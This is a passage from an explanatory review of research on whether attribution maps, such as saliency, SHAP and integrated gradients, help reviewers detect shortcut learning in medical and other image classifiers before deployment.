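Reviewers rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A reviewer who judges a model by its answers will therefore find little wrong with it before deployment, while its shortcut still works. Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people know something about dogs, and that reviewers who cannot judge the answers themselves might pay more attention to the maps.

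Other experiments from that year also found people fairly accepting of bad explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photographs with a model's help. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated good heatmaps at 5.37, heatmaps based on spurious features at 5.05 and random ones at 4.71. Most called the heatmaps reasonable even when the highlighted area was clearly not on the face, and faulty heatmaps did not significantly lower their trust in the model's predictions. Explanations can also make errors more convincing. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found this with example-based explanations of misread digits, and *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found it with a medical classifier.

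### A controlled test with an unknown shortcut

Reviewers may miss a shortcut because of a flaw in the explanation or a mistake in how they read it. Adebayo and colleagues measured both in 2022 experiments on X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty.

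A planted signal is useful for such a test only if the model relies on it. The team therefore gave each model a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for an image without the signal, $x+s$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that the signal accompanied in training. Suppose a model places 1,000 untagged X-rays outside the prepubertal group. If adding the tag moves 900 of them into that group, the score is 0.9. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

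The researchers then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the averages for hand X-rays and the hospital tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that passes only positive signals backward through the network.

| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
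|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row is the known spurious signal detection measure, which represents a reviewer who already suspects the tag and has tagged images to look at. The maps do reasonably well on this measure for both the tag and stripes. Every method did poorly at showing the model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the team knew what to look for.

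The second row shows the cause-for-concern measure, which is for a reviewer who has no tagged images. A high value means that the spurious model's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would alert this reviewer. That is clear for guided backpropagation, but with the other three methods the two models' maps are only weakly similar by their rule of thumb. Still, a reviewer with a single model has nothing to compare its maps with, and two sound models might differ just as much.

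Reviewers lack tagged images only in some cases. If the tag is common in the training data, held-back images from the same hospital will contain it too, and a reviewer who draws a large enough sample will see it highlighted. The third row, a version of the team's false alarm measure, suggests that a highlighted tag often doesn't mean the model uses it. Normal models that ignored the tag still produced maps that moderately resembled it. With input gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

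Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One kind, concept scores, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as the wrist, that the reviewer defines with example images. When the team tested for each spurious signal, the scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. They also did not falsely indicate reliance on the tag. But if a reviewer tested only medical concepts, the scores for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

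The third kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image was tagged, the spurious model's ranking contained more tagged training images, so a reviewer who chose a tagged test image could find the problem. A common quality check for these rankings is whether the top images share the test image's class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this check can give false confidence in a spurious model, since the planted signal occurs in only one class.

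### Warned and unwarned reviewers

For the human part of the study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. These are the median ratings:

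| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The team concludes that unwarned participants did not clearly reject the spurious model with any method, and that warned participants did so only with concept scores. The medians support this, since 3 is the middle of the scale. Still, some explanations were useful to unwarned participants. Without explanations, their median rating was 4 for both models. With SmoothGrad maps or concept scores, it was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one. A company that required a median rating of 4 would then have correctly approved the normal model and rejected the spurious one.

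A one-point difference is a weak basis for such a decision, though, because warned participants who saw no explanations rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one. The medians also don't show what share of participants would have approved the spurious model, which is the error rate an approval process needs. These experiments concern faults that nobody was trying to hide, whereas a developer can deliberately make attribution maps look acceptable.

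### Heat on a watermark the model ignores

Later work suggests the false alarms are a general problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, no pictures had a watermark. Networks from the first condition had an AUC of 0.92, which fell to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows that they used it. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 both on pictures like their training data and on pictures where the watermark was a shortcut.

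The team then added the watermark to test pictures and made maps with five attribution methods. In all three conditions, pixels under the watermark received roughly twice the average importance. In the first two conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this importance. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, gave similar results.

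For some methods, the maps even depended on how the software stored the pictures. The researchers reversed the encoding so that larger numbers stood for darker pixels, without changing the pictures themselves, and trained new networks that were about as accurate as the old ones. For networks that had seen watermarks in training, three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

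Clark and colleagues point out that a faithful map may highlight a harmless watermark, because a network may have to detect the watermark in order to discount it. The reviewer still cannot tell from the heat whether the network will fail when the watermark disappears. A reviewer could make the maps in this experiment before a shift, but they contain very little information about which networks will lose accuracy after it.

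Clark and colleagues want researchers to reexamine earlier successes with this in mind, including a well-known case in which a map exposed a horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark. They say the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. The COVID-19 finding is better supported because it doesn't depend on maps alone. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers and measured the effect on the network's output.

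### Information in the maps that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo and colleagues, replied to the 2022 experiments in the same year, beginning with the similarity measure. It compared artificial heatmaps that always pointed to the right thing with heatmaps of pure noise, using simple pictures of hearts and ovals. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished an ideal method from a useless one. The objection is fair, at least for such simple pictures, and it weakens the conclusions that rest on that measure.

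Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a second classifier. For each planted artifact (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged whether the remaining 60 models relied on the artifact, from one explanation at a time. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 50%.

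On flat shapes, integrated-gradients maps gave an accuracy of 80% for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was between 98.7% and 100%. It stayed above 98% even for images that lacked the artifact and were not from the class associated with it, although people could see nothing wrong in those maps. Explanations based on influential training images and on concepts also scored above chance, but on the three-dimensional shapes they were much less accurate than heatmaps.

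These results show that the maps contain information about the shortcut even when the artifact is absent from the image, but not that anyone could use this information to find an unknown shortcut. In each test, Cardozo and colleagues trained the second classifier on the maps of 70 models with the same artifact it then had to detect. To train such a classifier, a reviewer would have to suspect the right artifact already and plant it in dozens of models. A fairer test would be to train the second classifier on squares and stripes and then see whether it can recognize models that rely on noise.

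They acknowledge that people often cannot perceive the information, and they call for methods to extract it. Their reply corrects the claim that the explanations contain no signal, but the finding about human reviewers still holds.

### Shortcuts in sharpness and contrast

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) studied a real-data counterpart to the blurred background in the 2022 experiments. Chest X-rays differ in sharpness and contrast depending on the equipment, the settings and the manufacturer's software. These differences affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a heatmap centered on the lungs could look reasonable even if the model relied on the shortcut.

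Zhang and colleagues looked for the shortcut in the data, without using explanations. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, split them at random into two groups and altered the sharpness or contrast of one group. A network that learns to separate the groups can only be using the alteration, because no patient in either group shows signs of disease. They call such a network a shortcut detective. Before using it, they checked that it scored close to 0.5 on COVID-19 data they believed was free of the shortcut, and close to 1 when they added the shortcut to it.

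They then applied the detectives to COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Although the detectives had learned nothing about the disease, they separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three other collections, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.56.

A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on held-back images from COVIDx and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other collections. A model trained on the data without the shortcut had an AUC of 0.78 on its own held-back images and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. The detectives thus gave a useful warning before any diagnostic model existed, but someone first had to suspect sharpness and contrast. Zhang and colleagues note that chest X-rays may contain other shortcuts, each of which would need its own detective.

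## Does relying on the right features settle how a model treats changed inputs?

The reviews discussed so far failed because the explanation was misleading or because people didn't know what to look for. Even when the explanation is faithful and the reviewer reads it correctly, a pass can leave open what the model will do with unfamiliar data, as two very small models illustrate.

### Two models with identical explanations

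Let $x_1$ be the strength of the evidence for a lesion in a scan, from 0 to 1, and let $x_2$ be a scanner setting, such as the amount of sharpening. In the review data, $x_2$ stays between 0 and 0.8. The two models are

$$A(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \qquad\qquad B(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0,\; x_2 - 1)$$

Each model flags a scan if its output is above 0.5. When $x_2$ is at most 1, the last term of B is zero, and both models output $x_1$.

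Their integrated gradients are identical too. For a scan with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ and a baseline of zero, the scanner setting rises from 0 to 0.5 along the path and never reaches 1. Both models have a slope of 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$ throughout, so both get an attribution of 0.9 for the lesion and 0 for the scanner. The same happens for every scan in the review data. A reviewer would pass both models for relying entirely on the lesion, and would be right that they do, because B uses nothing else on these scans.

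Now a hospital starts using scanners with $x_2 = 2$. For a patient with $x_1 = 0.9$, A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so A flags the lesion and B misses it. B cannot flag anyone at this setting because its highest possible output is 0.

Accuracy tests on the review data can't distinguish the two models either, because the models give the same output for every scan and so have the same accuracy and AUC. The example is therefore an argument against relying on familiar data, whether for heatmaps or for accuracy tests. To tell the models apart, someone has to run them with $x_2$ above 1.

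Switching to another explanation method helps only if the new method evaluates the model in that range. Input gradients measure the slope at the scan itself, and occlusion sets a feature to zero, so neither does. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$ would, and for the same scan they would give the scanner setting an attribution of 1.0 in B and still 0 in A. But a reviewer would be unlikely to choose that baseline without already suspecting the scanner.

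The $\max(0, \cdot)$ in Model B is a standard building block of neural networks, even though the model looks contrived. If no training example activates such a unit, the unit doesn't affect the training error and can keep its initial weights. On OOD data, language models can also apply a heuristic that they didn't use on ID data.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The two models differ only far from the review data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in January 2024) that attributions can also fail to show how a model responds to small changes to the input they explain.

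The theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP, a method from game theory, averages how much the output changes when a feature's actual value replaces values drawn from the data, over many combinations of the other features.

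The baseline must also extend beyond the neighborhood of the input in question. The model class must be rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

In this setting, a user sees the attributions for one input and has to choose between two claims about the model nearby, for example that raising a feature slightly will raise the output or that it will lower it. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raise" 70% of the time will be right for 70% of the models whose output rises and 30% of those whose output falls. These two rates, the sensitivity and the specificity, add up to 1 for any amount of guessing. The theorems show that in the worst case, no way of reading the attributions does better:

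$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows the idea of the proof. One model outputs $x$. A second rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness both get an attribution of 1. But raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9. A user who sees only the attribution must make the same prediction about whether the output rises for both models, and will be wrong about one of them.

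One can adjust the function between the baseline and the neighborhood until the total has the required value. With many features, the model can be a sum of one-feature functions, each adjusted separately. A large positive attribution is therefore compatible with an output that rises, falls or stays the same when the feature increases.

The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions may still be informative about the models developers typically train. But a reviewer who relies on them needs some other reason to believe that the model is not one of the bad cases. An attribution still reveals the slope of a linear model, because that slope is the same everywhere, and the input gradient still gives the direction of the effect of a tiny change. A user who can run the model repeatedly can also measure the effect of a larger change directly. Here, a single run at $x = 1.1$ would be enough.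 Such a test is easy for a change that reviewers can make to existing images, such as extra sharpening, and much harder for a new patient population.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions. A single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions fail if they score each feature separately. Scoring features in groups can avoid that limit.

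### What a reviewer would need to know besides the explanation

A reviewer normally sees many explanations, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that for many kinds of model, even many explanations together don't determine the model. In their framework, a user starts with some background knowledge, such as that the model is a decision tree, which makes predictions by following a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The prediction for one input rules out all trees that would have given a different prediction, and the explanation then rules out all trees that would have produced a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if this last step also rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

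The table gives some of their results from the November 2026 version. An anchor is a rule, such as "age over 60", paired with the share of matching cases that get the same prediction. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different prediction.

| Explanation | Not informative if all the user knows is that the model is | Informative if the user knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | a smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | a smooth function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
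| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor that holds for most matching cases | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest one | a decision tree of any depth, or a continuous function | a decision tree with a known maximum depth |

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. A flexible enough model can match them all by changing its behavior in tiny regions, so they don't constrain its predictions anywhere else. This is true even for some models in which SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution, because the contribution at one feature value doesn't constrain the contribution at the next unless something limits how fast it can change.

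This standard is strict because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some behavior with certainty. A reviewer might be satisfied to learn that a behavior is unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave that version of the problem to future research. Their proofs also cover only tabular data, where each input is a list of measurements, and not images or text.

Their positive results suggest what a developer could supply along with the explanation. In the scanner example, suppose the developer guarantees that the model's slope never changes by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance. At $x_2 = 0.8$, the slope with respect to the scanner setting is 0. Moving to $x_2 = 2$ is a distance of 1.2, so the output can change by at most $\beta \times 1.2^2 / 2 = 0.72\beta$. A patient with an output of 0.9 will stay above the threshold of 0.5 if $\beta$ is less than about 0.56. No developer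 could give this guarantee for model B, because its slope jumps from 0 to −1 at $x_2 = 1$. The forecast depends on both the explanation and the guarantee, which a heatmap cannot provide.

Attributions can mislead even when they are used only to decide which features a model ignores. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model of two features whose data points lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, although the model's output depends on that feature. Computing SHAP values involves combining feature values from different data points, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs there so that the contributions to that feature's SHAP value canceled.

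They also found that if the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately and computes SHAP on the result, an average of zero does mean that the model ignores the feature, for all combinations of values that occur in the data. For model B, this check would correctly find that the scanner setting has no effect between 0 and 0.8, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a setting of 2.

### Networks that diagnose chest X-rays without the lungs

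Unlike the models in these examples, real models usually rely on several features at once, some of which are sound. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) studied this by deleting the part of the image a doctor would look at. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Some networks trained on full images, and others on images with the lungs removed or with only the lungs kept. The researchers cut along either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

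When the test images had the same kind of cut as the training images, every network did well. For effusion, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even for pneumonia, networks given images without the rectangle containing the lungs reached at least 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks had picked up more than these three facts from the remaining borders of the image. A radiology resident with five years of experience, shown images without the lungs, detected 2 of 35 cases of disease.

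The networks trained on full images also did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. For three conditions, their AUC on precisely cut-out lungs was near or below 0.5. The cutting may explain some of this. Lungs on a black background look very different from the training images, and the cut removes the heart and the edges of the lungs, where doctors look for some of these conditions. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the lungs, performance recovered.

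Sourget and colleagues then made SHAP maps of PadChest images, so these maps come from before any shift. For an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted the heart and, in some patients, a pacemaker. A reviewer who checks only whether the heart is highlighted would pass the network. One who looks for pacemakers would find the shortcut but couldn't tell from the maps how accurate the network would be without it. On images without the lungs, the maps highlighted areas at the edge of the image where the researchers saw no reason for a diagnosis. They also warn that maps of single images may miss shortcuts such as a scanner's noise pattern.

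On full X-rays from another collection, ChestX-ray14, networks trained without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, depending on the condition, as one would expect if they had relied on peculiarities of PadChest. But networks trained only on precisely cut-out lungs did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60, and networks trained on full images scored 0.56 to 0.72. The lungs-only networks could not have learned to use anything outside the lungs except their outline, so they should have been the safest choice according to a region check. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because they had not been trained on full X-rays. Still, training only on the lungs did not make a network work at another hospital.

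### The right place but the wrong property

Sourget and colleagues ran the same tests on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, and the results at first seemed more reassuring. Networks that diagnosed glaucoma had an AUC of 0.68 on full photographs, 0.78 when trained and tested on the optic disc alone, and 0.58 or less without it. Doctors look at the optic disc to diagnose glaucoma, and the SHAP maps highlighted it, along with the edges of the photograph.

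Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc, relative to the whole disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. To test whether the networks used it anyway, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs only. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0, and the researchers concluded that they could no longer take a heatmap highlighting the disc as evidence that a network was using it correctly. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse in a population with larger or smaller discs. The disc-only networks saw the disc on a black background, which makes its apparent size unusually easy to use, so the result may not carry over to networks trained on full photographs.

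*Signal or noise?* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in heart recordings. A heatmap that highlights the T-wave, the bump that follows each heartbeat, could mean that the network uses the wave's height, its shape, or the interval that ends with it. The heatmaps also varied between networks that differed only in their random training seed. All of the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was 0.52. A reviewer might therefore approve one network and question another even if the two were equally accurate.

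A classifier that relies on a shortcut in image texture can pass a region check perfectly. Suppose a classifier for a lung disease averages the graininess of the 1,000 pixels inside the lungs. In the training data, the sick patients come from a hospital whose scanners produce a graininess of 0.8, and the healthy ones come from a hospital whose scanners produce 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier is always right on this data. All the lung pixels and no others contribute to the score, so the 1,000 hottest pixels in the heatmap are exactly the lungs, and the IoU with a radiologist's outline is 1.0. At a third hospital, where the scanners also produce a graininess of 0.8, the classifier labels every patient sick, and the heatmap looks the same as before.

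The map shows only which parts of the image the classifier uses, so a classifier that relies on the cloudy patches of pneumonia could have the same map. Cropping the images to the lungs wouldn't remove the shortcut.

The sharpness and contrast differences that Zhang and colleagues found in COVID-19 data are shortcuts of this type, and so is the blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted in their images. A reviewer who suspects such a shortcut can test for it as they would for a hospital tag, by altering it in some X-rays and checking whether the classifier's score changes.

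### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

A network can also use another disease as a shortcut. Patients with one serious condition often have others, so the network can learn to treat any sign of illness as evidence for all of them. The sign is medically relevant and looks it, and it may be in the same organ as the disease the network is supposed to detect.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) developed an image generator that adds a disease to a real X-ray and keeps the rest of the patient's anatomy largely the same. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six conditions used in the later tests, the intended disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the edits. The team started with X-rays that had no abnormal findings, added one condition at a time and recorded how the models' predictions for all six conditions changed. Because probabilities from different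 models are hard to compare, the team converted each probability to a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole dataset.

In all four publicly available models, adding one disease also raised the predictions for others. The effect was largest in ElixrB, a large general-purpose chest X-ray model, whose predictions for pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 points.

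Some of these increases may be correct. When the team asked for edema, the generator also enlarged the heart in 92% of the images, compared with 35% to 50% for other conditions. The edits may also contain changes that people cannot see. And percentiles can exaggerate a change, because a small increase in probability moves an image past many others if most predictions are close together. But none of this readily explains why adding edema would make a hernia seem more likely.

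For one of the models, Cooke and colleagues also compared saliency maps from before and after each edit. The maps' focus moved to the added disease, not to the area where the predicted disease would normally appear. Maps can therefore help identify this kind of shortcut if the reviewer has pairs of images that differ in a known way. On a single map, heat on a lung mass would look reasonable for a prediction of pneumonia, since both are in the lungs. Comparing maps this way needs no data from a new hospital, so a reviewer could do it before release.

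The team then trained a new network on real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 136,000 synthetic ones. It largely stopped treating one disease as evidence for another, and even tended to underestimate a second disease, because each edit had added only one. The team compared it with a public model trained only on real NIH images. On PadChest, which neither had trained on, the new network had a higher AUC for five of the six conditions. AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90 for hernia and from 0.76 to 0.80 for edema, but fell slightly for lung mass. The extra training images or other differences in training could explain part of the gain.

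ElixrB did better than the new network on PadChest for four of the six conditions, even though it relied strongly on other diseases. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the new network. ElixrB had trained on far more data, possibly including some from the same source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut. But a reviewer who rejected ElixrB for its shortcuts and approved the new network would have chosen the model worse at detecting pneumonia in these patients.

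## Chest X-ray classifiers: do better attribution maps go with better accuracy after a shift?

ElixrB did better at pneumonia despite its shortcuts, but two networks are too few to test the ranking claim, that models with better explanations do better after a shift. Viviano and colleagues trained many networks for a 2021 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used several training methods that should have improved both the attribution maps and the accuracy, and checked whether maps and accuracy improved together.

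### Three tasks with a reversed shortcut

In each task, a shortcut predicts the label in the training data and the opposite label in the test data. The first task uses the artificial images with one or two crosses and a box in the corner. It has 500 training images and 128 test images, and the marked region covers the crosses.

The second task is to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from two datasets, PadChest and NIH, where the shortcut is which dataset an X-ray came from. There are 5,542 training images and 2,770 test images. Earlier work had found that networks trained on this mixture often rely on the patient's shoulder, so the team marked a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, rather than an outline of the heart.

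The third task is to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut is the view, meaning the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals prefer to send the beam from back to front but often reverse it when a patient is too ill to get into position, so the view can indicate illness. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the view a well-documented source of domain shift. In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases have one view, and in the 1,348 test images, 90% of them have the other. Experts drew boxes to mark the pneumonia.

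The team used ResNet-18, a small image network, for every task and trained it 10 times per method from different random seeds.

### Training a network to disregard the rest of the image

Masked training is the simplest of the five alternatives to ordinary training. It shuffles all pixels outside the marked region in the training images, so the network never trains on an intact shoulder or corner box. The team then tests the network on complete images.

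ActDiff, short for activation difference, shows the network both versions of each training image, the complete one $x$ and the shuffled one $x_{\text{masked}}$. It penalizes any difference in the network's internal response:

$$L_{\text{ActDiff}} = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \, \lVert o_l(x_{\text{masked}}) - o_l(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $L_{\text{clf}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $o_l$ is the output of layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the layer has two units that output (3, 1) for the complete image and (0, 5) for the shuffled one. The distance between these is 5, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero when nothing outside the marked region affects the layer.

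GradMask changes the heatmap directly. With $m$ equal to 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, it adds a penalty for steep gradients outside:

$$L_{\text{GradMask}} = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial \, |\hat{y}_0 - \hat{y}_1|}{\partial x} \cdot (1 - m) \right\rVert_2$$

The fraction is the input gradient of the difference between the network's outputs for the two classes, so GradMask can't penalize a feature whose effect has leveled off. ActDiff doesn't have this problem because it measures the response to an actual change in the image.

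The remaining two methods are the penalty from Ross and colleagues and an adversarial method. In the latter, a second network is trained to detect from the classifier's internal activity whether an image had its surroundings shuffled, and the classifier is trained to prevent that detection.

For each trained network, the team computed the IoU between the marked regions and three kinds of map (input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion) on 100 test images.

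### Overlap and AUC after the reversal

On the artificial images, overlap and AUC rose together. Networks trained with ActDiff or the adversarial method counted the crosses instead of relying on the box, and their maps highlighted the box less. Masked training was an exception even here, because its networks solved the task but their maps still highlighted the box.

On real X-rays, the link largely disappeared. The table gives averages over the 10 networks for each method.

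| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | Pneumonia: AUC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
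| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

For enlarged hearts, masked training gave the highest AUC. Its overlap rose when measured with integrated gradients but fell slightly when measured with input gradients and occlusion. ActDiff gave by far the best overlap but raised the AUC by only 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from random variation across 10 runs.

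For pneumonia, the ordinary networks had learned to rely on the X-ray view and ranked most pairs of patients backwards, with an AUC of 0.20. ActDiff had the highest AUC, 0.68, but the lowest integrated-gradients overlap, 0.02 compared with 0.05 for the ordinary networks. GradMask had the best input-gradient overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Because that is still far above the ordinary networks' AUC, GradMask may have removed much of the shortcut without teaching the networks to recognize pneumonia.

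Six averages are too few to estimate a correlation, but Viviano and colleagues also plotted every individual network. Overlap and AUC were positively correlated in the artificial task but not in either X-ray task. They now doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model is overfitted.

One comparison in their data is more favorable to maps. The team also trained ordinary networks on X-rays in which the disease was unrelated to the site or view, and tested them on similar images. These networks had a higher AUC than those trained with the shortcut (0.93 against 0.70 for hearts, 0.76 against 0.20 for pneumonia) and a higher overlap score with integrated gradients (0.42 against 0.33 for hearts, 0.10 against 0.05 for pneumonia). On average, the maps were worse when the training data contained a shortcut. However, the two groups were tested on different images, which may account for part of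 the gap. A reviewer with a single network would also need to know what score to expect. Heart networks trained with the shortcut scored 0.33, while pneumonia networks trained without it scored 0.10, so a passing score from one task would be useless in the other.

### How much the X-ray results prove

The maps come from the shifted test images, so the experiment doesn't strictly test a forecast. This matters less than it would at a new hospital, because the training data already contain every combination of site and diagnosis, and the reversal changes only how common each one is. A given X-ray produces the same map whichever set it belongs to, so a reviewer using held-back training data would have seen the same kinds of maps in different proportions, although the average overlap might have differed.

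A bigger problem is that the team tuned the strength of each penalty on validation images in which the correlation was already reversed, and developers rarely have such images. When the team repeated the experiment with five seeds, a fixed penalty strength and validation images that matched the training data, most of the benefit in the pneumonia task disappeared. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.92 on the validation images and 0.37 after the reversal, compared with 0.33 for ActDiff and 0.43 for masked training, which did best. In the heart task, masked training and GradMask still helped, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.74 compared with 0.64 for ordinary training.

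Validation scores did not predict the drop in the heart task either. Every method's AUC fell from between 0.93 and 0.98 before the reversal to between 0.59 and 0.78 after it, and the method with the lowest validation score had the highest AUC after the reversal. An attribution map score from before the shift would have been most valuable for these networks, but the team reports only their AUCs.

Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts were large and their samples small. The large shifts should have made a link easier to find, because a complete reversal exposes any reliance on the shortcut, as it did with the artificial images. But the small samples weaken the result. For masked training in the pneumonia task, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.16 across runs.

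The marked regions are another weakness, especially the circle in the heart task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the circle covers 40% of the image and the heart 10%, and that a network relies on the heart alone. The IoU calculation keeps the hottest 40% of the pixels. The heart makes up a quarter of these, and the rest come from faint, random heat elsewhere. About a third of the rest will fall in the circle by chance, so the intersection is 20% of the image and the union is 60%. The IoU is therefore 0.33, no better than the ordinary networks scored, even though the map correctly singled out the heart.

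The pneumonia boxes have the opposite problem, since they are small and all the scores are low. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, a random heat map would score about 0.05, the same as the ordinary networks score with integrated gradients. Hong, Chen and colleagues also found, in *From Attribution to Action*, that training with imprecise masks can lower accuracy on natural photographs.

Finally, the maps may have misrepresented what the networks relied on. The three kinds of map disagreed about whether masked training had improved the overlap, so at least one of them was wrong. Networks that rely on the right evidence might therefore still be more robust, but that doesn't help a reviewer, who has to use the same kinds of maps.

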